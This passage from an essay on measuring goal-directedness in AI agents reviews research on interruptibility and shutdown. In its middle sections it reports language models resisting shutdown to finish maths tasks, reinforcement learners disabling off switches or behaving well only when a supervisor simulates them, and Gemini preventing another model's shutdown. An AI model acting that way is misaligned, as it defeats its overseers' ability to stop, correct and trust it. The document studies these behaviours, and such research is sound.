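Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. Thorstad explains this with two preferences. Unconditionally, the dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it. If someone has asked the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Agent A could have similar preferences, and its target would then be "finish the tasks unless someone says stop". That target is as fixed as agent B's. A's behaviour again fits two descriptions, one in which the operator gave A a new target and one in which the operator only triggered a clause in the old one.

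A stop command can also carry information. Thorstad points out that an agent that cares about people's welfare may take the command as a sign that continuing would have terrible consequences. The agent may then stop because its beliefs have changed, in which case it is using the operator as a source of information, like a thermometer. An observer could test for this by letting the agent see that the operator is mistaken. Suppose the operator says "stop" because of a fire alarm, and the agent can see on a camera that burnt toast set it off. An agent that only wanted the information would carry on, while an agent that obeys commands would stop.

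Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad reviews, avoid rewarding an agent for prolonging its own run. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the run longer. Cullen and colleagues compare the coins an agent collects with the most that any agent could collect in a run of the same length:

$$\mathrm{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_{l} \Pr(L = l \mid \pi)\, \frac{E_\pi(C \mid L = l)}{E_{\pi_l^*}(C \mid L = l)}$$

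$L$ is the length of the run, $C$ is the number of coins, and $\pi_l^*$ is the best policy for a run of length $l$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and four in a long one. An agent that always prolongs the run collects four coins and has a usefulness of 1. An agent that prolongs half of its runs collects only 2.5 coins on average, but its usefulness is also 1 because it does as well as possible for the length of each run. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance whenever a longer run would do more good, as in this example, where the average loss is 1.5 coins.

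If an observer scored agents A and B this way, both would get 1, since A does everything it can before the operator stops it. The score no longer penalizes A for obeying, but it doesn't penalize B for disobeying either, so the observer needs a second measure. Cullen and colleagues use one they call neutrality, the uncertainty in bits about how long a run will last. Agent A would score 1 bit, because half of its runs are short, and agent B would score 0. But A's bit comes entirely from the operator, so A would also score 0 if the operator never said "stop".

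### Safe interruptibility

Whether the operator is treated as part of the environment also affects what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It often rains, and on half of the trips the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers want it to carry boxes when it can.

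Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. They write the behaviour of an interruptible agent as

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is an action. $\pi$ is the agent's normal policy, and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, such as "stand still". $I(h)$ says whether the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is an upper limit on how often the interruption takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong insist that $\theta$ and $I$ belong to the agent, not to its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough learning, its normal policy is as good as it would be if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

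Whether the remedy works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. To update it, Q-learning assumes the next action will be the best one available, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from its normal policy, even when the operator has imposed another.

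The warehouse shows why, if we compare a single trip with a single sorted box and count a reward one step later as worth 0.9 of an immediate one (an invented figure). Sorting a box is worth 0.6. The estimates for going outside are as follows:

| Learning method | Shutdown recorded as an event outdoors | Shutdown recorded as the robot's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.45, stays in | 0.90, goes out |
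| Sarsa | 0.45, stays in | 0.45, stays in |
| Repaired Sarsa | 0.45, stays in | 0.90, goes out |

The rain and the operator are the same in every case, but the estimate depends on how the shutdown is classified and which learning method is used. If the shutdown counts as an event outdoors, carrying a box seems to fail half the time, so both Q-learning and Sarsa give an estimate of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If it counts as the robot's own action, "carry a box" keeps its value of 1 and "shut down" is a separate action worth 0. Q-learning then uses only the higher value, which gives $0.9 \times 1 = 0.90$, while Sarsa averages over both actions because both keep happening.

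A safely interruptible robot is oblivious to its operator rather than obedient. It goes outside as though the operator did not exist, and doesn't resist being carried back in. Sometimes people want an agent to plan for interruptions instead. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that the operator switches off at two o'clock every night. It should bring its work to a convenient point beforehand, so it has to treat the operator's schedule as a fact about its environment. They think this case may need a completely different solution.

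Their guarantees also hold only in the limit of endless learning. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so at first the interruptions can't take effect every time, although $\theta$ may approach 1 later. With these caveats, Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealized agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist interruption.

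### When someone changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize the idea to any situation in which the action that happens may differ from the one the agent chose. They add one ingredient to the usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

A modified-action Markov decision process adds to a Markov decision process the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This probability can describe the effect of an operator who overrides the agent, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy and blocks some actions.

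Four learning methods were tested on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the goal.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
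|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward overall. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that evolution strategies in their basic form take every modification into account. The overall pattern is clear, although the repaired Sarsa (which they call virtual Sarsa) sometimes switched between strategies late in training, probably because of an unstable training setting.

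Designers would want an agent to leave both the off switch and the whisky alone, but no method achieved this on both grids. The supervisor and the whisky both interfere with the agent's actions, and each method either allows for such interference or ignores it. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both right by treating the whisky's effect as part of how the environment works and the supervisor's effect as a modification of the agent's actions. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky and would still ignore the off switch. The designer makes this distinction because people want the agent to guard against drunkenness but not against its supervisor, and nothing in the physics of the two grids requires it.

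A third experiment shows how much an agent can gain from treating its supervisor as part of the environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

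| Strategy | Learned by | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose reality, exploit the flaw everywhere | Q-learning, repaired Sarsa | −2.6 |
| Choose the simulation, exploit the flaw everywhere | ordinary Sarsa | 0.6 |
| Choose reality, do the task properly everywhere | none of the four | 1.8 |
| Choose reality, behave well only in the simulation | evolution strategies | 2.7 |

An observer who tests for the target "exploit the flaw in reality" would find that evolution strategies reach it despite the supervisor and that Q-learning never does. Langlois and Everitt still consider Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms, because the supervisor catches them every time and so learns that the reward is flawed.

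Kenton and colleagues include an agent of this kind in their causal test. When a human can override an action, they use one variable for the agent's decision and another for the action that takes place. The decision affects the world only through the action. An operator who sometimes overrides the agent has the same role as the ice in the previous section, which sometimes sent the mouse the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues note that the agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the overriding. In their diagram, the operator is therefore part of the environment that a competent agent adapts to.

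### The dispute over Flint's and Soares's essays

Readers of the two essays disagreed, though not in those terms, about whether the operator belongs to the environment. One reader of Flint's essay proposed that a program is an optimizing AI if adding it to some environment creates an optimizing system for an interesting task. The reader noted that this definition includes accounting software, because an accountant using the software reliably produces correct accounts. The reader suggested that the definition might be repaired by requiring the whole system to be robust to any human behaviour in the environment. Accounting software would then not qualify, because it produces nothing if the accountant goes to lunch.

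But switching the program off is human behaviour too, so the repair, read strictly, excludes every AI that people can switch off, including agent A, and admits agent B. The same reader argued that as AI systems take on more tasks, they become robust to more perturbations, "possibly including" attempts to turn them off. The "possibly" is warranted, because an agent that copes with closed roads and missing files may still have no defence against somebody who cuts its power, just as the self-driving car from an earlier section recovered from pushes but not from memory faults.

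In a comment on Soares's essay, one reader objected that a language model might "want" things only in the sense that it pursues whatever the prompt asks for and adapts its plans when something goes wrong. People could then change what it wants by changing the prompt. The reader thought that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this, and accused Soares of relying on two meanings of the word. Another reader replied that an agent still wants something even if a prompt made it want it. This reader thought that whether people can see and control what an AI wants is an important question, but that the definition of wanting shouldn't answer it in advance.

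The reply seems correct about the definition. A robot that will carry a vase wherever its memory indicates is still very good at getting vases to places. The objection identifies what matters for safety, but it overlooks timing. Agent B accepts any list of tasks that the operator writes at the start, so the operator can control its target by changing the prompt, but it then ignores the word "stop". To show that people can control an agent's target, an observer has to change the target during a run as well as before it.

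A later review posted under Soares's essay describes several ways an AI could be good at long tasks without treating people as obstacles to remove. For example, it might want both to finish a task and to act with integrity and be helpful, and the second desire could outweigh the first when they conflict. Such an agent would remove every obstacle except the operator, and its score for "all tasks finished" would match agent A's.

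### Shutdown experiments on language models

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, tested whether language models resist being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues published a long version of the study in 2026, which Thorstad summarizes. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

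The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they specified that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. An instruction that shutdown should take priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%.

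Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, since the researchers told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that this was one study of one task in which no serious harm could occur, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated a similar set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and reported how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version of the test.

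| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

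The researchers also tried the two clearest sets of instructions on o3 and o4-mini, and found no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. They conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The user had asked the model both to answer the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting the answers. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress.

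The 7% is not directly comparable with Palisade's figures. Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, so a model that looked around before complying would fail this test but pass Palisade's. Even with a perfect score over 1,000 runs, an observer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and the researchers accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

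Palisade's clarified instructions hadn't eliminated resistance, so the Google DeepMind researchers tried them in their own environment. The instructions worked less well there than Google DeepMind's wording, which suggests that the wording accounts for at least part of the difference between the two studies.

One commenter doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone asked to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anybody came to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the situation was more like an escape room. If a voice announced that picking up the key would end the game early, a player might well assume that this was part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning offers some support for the researcher's view. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part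 of the real challenge, and that share rose to 89% with the advance warning.

### What each side assumes, and how to tell them apart

Palisade's measure of resistance treats the shutdown as an obstacle between the model and its maths problems. If the target is "answer the problems", a model that resists in 90% of the runs overcomes the obstacle 90% of the time. Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks, and don't claim that the models want to survive. The Google DeepMind researchers treat the user as the one who sets the target. On their account, the user set two conflicting targets without saying which came first, and the models complied once the user specified the order.

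These two accounts are compatible, because a user can set a target at the start of a run and be an obstacle to it ten minutes later. An observer could send three different commands to find out which account fits a given model better.

| What the agent is after | Told to switch tasks midway | Shut down midway | Shut down after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the assigned task | resists | resists | accepts |
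| Staying switched on | accepts | resists | resists |
| Doing what the operator last asked | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Google DeepMind's results cover the two shutdown columns. With the original instructions, Gemini usually didn't comply with shutdown midway through the task and always complied after finishing, which fits an agent pursuing the assigned task. With the clearest instructions, it complied midway every time, which fits an agent that does what the operator asks. Neither result fits an agent whose main goal is to stay switched on. However, the table applies only if the agent believes the messages, and a model that suspects a puzzle may not believe them. The researchers also say the environment is too noisy to rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

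Commenters disagreed about how reassuring this was. One argued that, whatever its task, an agent can work out afresh in every conversation that being switched off would prevent it from finishing. An explicit instruction may stop it from resisting shutdown, but won't prevent other unwelcome behavior that follows from the same reasoning. Another distinguished a model that adopts the goal in its prompt, which is a powerful and dangerous tool, from a model with a goal of its own that it carries from one conversation to the next. Giving shutdown priority in the prompt should work on the first model but not the second.

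A third commenter proposed an experiment in which developers instil a goal through further training, leave it out of the prompt, and ask the model to shut down before it has achieved the goal. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected more resistance in this case. If clear instructions still reduced the resistance to zero, the operator would be setting the target even against the model's training. If they didn't, Soares's description of the operator as an obstacle would fit that model.

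In a later study, reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model it had a friendly history with in 99.7% of trials. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that companies hardly ever stress it in practice. But Song, one of the later study's researchers, told Fortune that their prompts contained no language stressing the goal's importance.

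Emphasis on the goal therefore can't explain the 99.7% rate, although the instructions may have been unclear in some other way. Self-preservation doesn't obviously explain it either, because the model that acted wasn't the one facing shutdown. The counterpart of Google DeepMind's test would tell the model plainly that the other model's shutdown takes priority over everything else and measure how far the rate falls.

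## Whether a verdict that depends on the observer can still be objective

One designer can have good reasons to count a supervisor as part of an agent's environment, while another has good reasons to leave the same supervisor out. Observers who agree on all the inputs to a perturbation test get the same verdict, but it is less clear whether anything about the system makes one choice of inputs correct. Most researchers who have asked this write about agency, which they usually take to include having a goal.

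### The argument from reference frames

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is always relative to commitments that an observer brings to a system. Their argument has three premises:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs.
2. To decide whether a system meets any of these conditions, an observer needs a commitment that the system doesn't supply.
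3. The choice of that commitment is arbitrary.

They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, their name for the four commitments together.

The four conditions come largely from *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Abel and colleagues defend the second premise separately for each. For the boundary, they use cases like the person with the stick. For the source of action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They argue that what counts as the source depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as in the causal test by Kenton and colleagues. For goals, they point out that an observer can describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock.

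The last condition is adaptivity. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat changes its output with the temperature but keeps following the same rule, so whether it is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change.

These examples show that an observer needs a frame, but not that the verdict changes whenever the frame does. Someone comparing the sizes of London and Ely has to choose between population and area, but London is bigger by either measure. Similarly, every plausible frame might count a crow as an agent and not a pebble. The conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but two of the four supporting claims are explicitly about some or many systems. An observer who accepts any frame can get either answer about the crow. But Abel and colleagues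 require the alternatives to be plausible only when they discuss boundaries and sources of action, and not when they discuss goals and adaptivity.

The third premise is weaker than the second. Having several options doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary, because some may be better than others. Abel and colleagues ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and a good answer would make the choice less arbitrary. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical and that they offer no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof. Without a definition, nobody can say how many frames would reverse a given verdict, or how strange those frames would have to be.

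### A probe that could not find the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They consider the two places where an observer might look for a goal, and find problems with both:

1. A measure based on behaviour depends on how the observer defines the goal and models the agent.
2. A system's internal states don't contain a distinct trace of each goal.
3. So a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

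They base the first premise partly on the difficulty of telling "any cheese" from "this cheese". They also describe two mice competing for the same piece, where one sees the other walk away and has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The methods they discuss for solving such problems take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows, so an observer has to simplify. This makes goals hard to measure but not subjective, just as the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position even though nobody can calculate the answer.

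For the second premise, Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. But what the mouse will find depends on which things around it are yellow, not on who is watching. Similarly, whether a key fits depends on the lock as well as the key, but that doesn't make the fit a matter of perspective.

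Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. In both tasks a straight boundary separated the two classes of data points, so training was sure to succeed. They then trained probes, which are separate programs, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had been trained on. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, although they concede that the probes' own learning biases may explain the result.

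A much smaller network shows how a probe can miss information contained in the weights. It has one input $x$ and two weights, $a$ and $b$, and it answers "yes" if $abx$ is above zero. The first task is to say yes to positive numbers, which requires $a$ and $b$ to have the same sign, and the second is to say yes to negative numbers, which requires opposite signs. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, and (−2, 3) and (2, −3) solve the second. No linear probe can sort these four networks by task, because it can only add up multiples of the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A probe that multiplied the two weights could sort them.

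A non-linear probe could in principle learn such a rule for larger networks, but it might need far more than 1,000 examples. If the networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, the difference must come from their weights, whether or not a probe detects it. The experiment also didn't test Xu and Rivera's (2024) method, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticize. That method trains probes on activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input.

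These networks probably don't have goals at all. They label points and have no end state to which they return after a disturbance. A failure to identify their training task is therefore weak evidence about an agent that plans a route through a maze. El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mouse brains that track the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard cite this as evidence that mice needn't represent the goal itself, but it also suggests that researchers can find something inside an animal that corresponds to pursuing a goal.

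Even if both premises were true, a score would still give some information about the system. Although MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, describes a relation between a mouse's behaviour and a chosen model, a mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0 in the grid where the 80% mouse scores 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard's position is milder than their title suggests, because they would accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

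### Velocity is relative too

Physicists use the term "reference frame" for the point of view from which they measure motion. A passenger walks forward at 1.5 metres per second in a train that travels at 30. Relative to the carriage the passenger moves at 1.5 metres per second, and relative to the track at 31.5. Neither figure is an opinion, and an observer on the platform can work out the other's result by subtracting the speed of the train:

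$$v_{\text{train}} = v_{\text{track}} - 30$$

At speeds near that of light, a more complicated rule applies. If goal-directedness is relative in this way, a measurement can be objective even if Abel and colleagues are right that every measurement needs a frame.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly treats claims about agents as relative to what the observer records, over what period, and under what policy for maintaining the system. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only when these choices match.

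The comparison with velocity works best for the weights of the perturbations. An observer who knows how often the self-driving car recovers from pushes and how often it recovers from memory faults can calculate its score for any mix of the two. Converting a score from one target to another is also easy if the first observer recorded exactly where every run ended.

Other choices have no conversion rule like the one for velocity, which needs only the speed of the train. If a mouse has been tested with only one piece of cheese, an observer can't calculate its score for "this piece when there is another one nearby" without running a new test. If the boundary moves from the whole mouse to its brain, the observer needs to know how often the eyes are wrong to calculate the new MEG score.

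Another difference counts against Abel and colleagues. Physicists treat all steadily moving frames as equivalent because they found that the laws of physics take the same form in each. Nobody has made a comparable discovery about goals. Some ways of describing a mouse lead to good predictions and others to bad ones, so the frames for describing goals may not be equivalent.

### Descriptions that predict better

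The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of belief and desire on this difference. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing them item by item. A pattern can be real even if nobody has noticed it, or if its description contains some errors.

The 80% mouse shows how this works. Suppose an observer watches 1,000 runs, with the cheese on a random side each time, and wants to send a colleague who knows where the cheese was a record of the mouse's choices. Listing left or right for every run takes 1,000 bits. If both know that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, an efficient code for its choices needs only about

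$$1000 \times (-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 722 \text{ bits}$$

The description "it wants cheese and is fairly good at getting it" therefore saves about 278 bits, minus the few needed to state it, while "it wants to be on the left" saves none. The saving per run, 0.278 bits, is the MEG score of 0.19 nats converted to bits. Anyone who uses the first description saves the same number of bits, whether or not they like attributing goals to mice.

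Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who adopts Dennett's approach has to give up on objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Dennett did accept that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that no deeper fact would show which was the real one. But his claim is about descriptions that are equally good, and it doesn't make bad descriptions as valid as good ones.

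Such ties arise partly because observers can trade accuracy for simplicity, as Samengo points out about the demon that takes weekends off. Someone who checks the gas once a day and ignores the weekly pattern needs about 0.86 bits a day to record where it is. A description that mentions weekends needs almost none. If that description takes 15 more bits to state (an invented figure), it becomes shorter in total after 18 days. Until then, the cruder description is better because of the amount of data, not the observer's taste.

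The number of bits needed to state a description still depends on the language, as it did for the simplicity of goals. Dennett's criterion also can't distinguish between two targets that have always coincided, because describing the system as pursuing either one saves the same number of bits. It does rule out describing a rock as wanting to be taken for a rock, since this description predicts nothing that "it is a rock" doesn't.

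### Conditions that an observer could check

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection points to an unwelcome consequence of Abel and colleagues' view but doesn't show that any of its premises is false. But Kagan and colleagues also propose a condition that is meant to depend only on how a system processes information.

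They distinguish three classes of system. Class I systems react to each input without any memory. Class II systems remember earlier inputs but always process them by the same rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

$I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, and $\mathcal{G}$ specifies how the response changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III isn't enough.

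They simulated one example of each class and measured how strongly it responded to a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The first was a thermostat-like switch, whose response stayed constant. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. Its response settled after an initial period. The third was a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and its response grew markedly after about half a minute.

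But whether a rule has changed depends on what the observer counts as part of the rule. For example, a thermostat might lower its setting by 0.1 degrees each time it heats. An observer who describes only how it responds to room temperature will find that its rule changes. Another could say that it always follows the same rule, which is to heat and then lower the setting whenever the temperature is below the setting. An observer can describe every Class III system in this second way, by counting $\mathcal{T}_t$ as a memory and $\mathcal{G}$ as part of a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues do so for the ordinary memristor. They also list "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat is one that switches on and off. Their condition therefore seems to need a frame of the kind Abel and colleagues describe for adaptivity.

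Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, removes one of the observer's choices by considering every option. Biehl wants to know which parts of a simulated world belong together as one entity, and requires every part of an entity to make every other part more probable. For any way of dividing a pattern into parts, Biehl compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. The pattern's final score is the lowest value over all divisions:

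$$\min_{\text{divisions}} \log_2 \frac{\Pr(\text{whole})}{\Pr(\text{part}_1)\Pr(\text{part}_2)\cdots}$$

Three coins have all landed heads, and two of them are glued together so that they always match. The probability of three heads is 1/4. If an observer divides the pattern into three separate coins, the product of the parts' probabilities is 1/8 and the score is 1 bit, which suggests that the three belong together. If the observer divides it into the glued pair and the loose coin, the product is 1/4 and the score is 0. The lowest score is 0, so the three coins are not one entity. The glued pair alone is one entity, because it scores 1 bit.

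An observer doesn't have to choose the division but still has to supply the variables and their probabilities. Biehl works out how the score for a given division changes when someone rearranges the variables, a small counterpart to the conversion rule for velocity. The calculation isn't feasible for large systems without approximations. A soap bubble also qualifies as an entity, and the calculation doesn't identify goals, which Biehl leaves out of the thesis.

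### Targets from self-maintenance

Some theoretical biologists think living things set their own targets. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde required an agent to determine its own goals or norms. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, derive such norms from how an organism keeps itself going. A cell continually rebuilds its membrane and proteins, which in turn do the rebuilding. If the process stops, the cell falls apart, so some states are better for the cell than others, whatever an observer thinks.

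López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as such an organization's tendency to move towards states that keep it viable. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because a designer or user chose its target. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature doesn't either, because it is only settling into equilibrium.

To test whether a system maintains itself, they recommend interrupting one of the parts on which it relies and seeing whether the system restores it. A cell that loses some of its receptors can make new ones, while a thermostat with a broken sensor stays broken. This resembles a perturbation test, with the system's own working parts as the target. One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, looks at "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects:

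$$\mathrm{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

$W(i)$ is the importance of interpreter $i$ to the system's survival. $\chi_{\text{internal}}$ is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter and 0 if not, and $\chi_{\text{functional}}$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting.

A heating system might have two equally important interpreters, a sensor and a relay, and a technician who replaces them when they wear out. The index is 0 if the boundary excludes the technician and 1 if it includes the technician. A defender could reply that the technician would survive without the heating system, whereas the parts of a cell depend on one another. That is a good reply, and experiments could confirm it, but it means that researchers have to compare boundaries before they can use the index. López-Díaz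 and Gershenson accept this. In their procedure, the investigator first declares a boundary, a timescale and a phenomenon, and they call self-maintenance "always a hypothesis relative to this target". They also recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible boundaries.

Survival doesn't always identify the right target either. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. The journey kills the fish but continues its lineage, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of the two is the system. Survival also explains why a mouse needs food, but not whether it is after this piece of cheese or any cheese. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to fill this gap by treating particular goals as temporary attractors, states that an animal's sensing and movement tend towards for a while. They connect these goals to the animal's self-maintenance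 through a network of means and ends.

An AI agent whose servers other people power and repair doesn't maintain itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that current AI systems can become very skilled while lacking "intrinsic viability", meaning that success or failure doesn't affect whether they continue to exist. On this account, GPT-OSS-20B had no goal of its own in the maze experiments, even in mazes where it reached the goal square every time, because the researchers had chosen the square. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't rule out that engineers could one day build machines with intrinsic viability.

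Where an agent's goal came from makes no difference to how the agent copes with obstacles. A perturbation test is a better guide than the goal's history to whether the agent will get past a locked door or a stop command. The self-maintenance account is better suited to asking whether anything can go well or badly for the agent itself.

It also gives little help in choosing a target for an AI agent. The target could be whatever people assigned, but the developer, the operator and the user may have assigned different ones. Some tendencies come from none of these assignments. GPT-OSS-20B's preference for picking up useless keys wasn't in its instructions and did nothing to keep the model running. If the preference came from training, as the researchers suspect, nobody assigned it and it serves none of the model's own needs.

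### Describing goal-directedness before explaining it

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of what goal-directedness is from the question of what explains it. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the paper warns that researchers who confuse the two may mistake a theory of goal-directedness for goal-directedness itself. On this view, an animal's behaviour is goal-directed whether or not anyone finds it useful to explain the animal in terms of goals.

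*Mistakes in action* concentrates on survival goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with nutrients. Among other requirements, actions that serve these goals must happen only when the body needs them. A marker for the goal, rather than the goal itself, starts and stops such an action. For instance, people usually stop eating when they feel full, long before most of the nutrients have reached their tissues.

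An animal can make a mistake when a marker misleads it. Suppose a rat drinks water with an artificial sweetener that contains no energy. An observer who uses the sweetener as a perturbation to separate two targets would find that the rat reaches "something sweet" but misses "something nourishing", and might conclude that it was pursuing sweetness. On Hill and colleagues' account, the rat could instead be pursuing nourishment and making a mistake. Both descriptions fit the same drinking, so to prefer the second, the observer needs a reason to think that the drinking is supposed to provide nourishment. The rat's biology may supply that reason.

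Rajcic and Søgaard cite this work with approval and propose to treat goal-directedness as a phenomenon that comes before its role in explanation. This fits poorly with their claim that a score reveals only the relation between a system and a model. If goal-directedness exists whether or not anyone finds it useful in explanations, a score can be an accurate or inaccurate measure of it. They could still hold that every existing measure is inadequate, but that is a weaker claim than saying nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

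### Whether the system favours one set of choices

These authors disagree about whether anything in a system favours one set of choices over the others. Abel and colleagues think that an observer must first adopt a principle for choosing frames, and that the system doesn't supply one. A defender of real patterns would say that predictive success is such a principle, and that the world determines which frames satisfy it. Abel and colleagues mention this principle as a candidate, and could reply that preferring good predictions is itself a commitment. It is, but anyone who runs a perturbation test to predict what a system will do next has already made that commitment.

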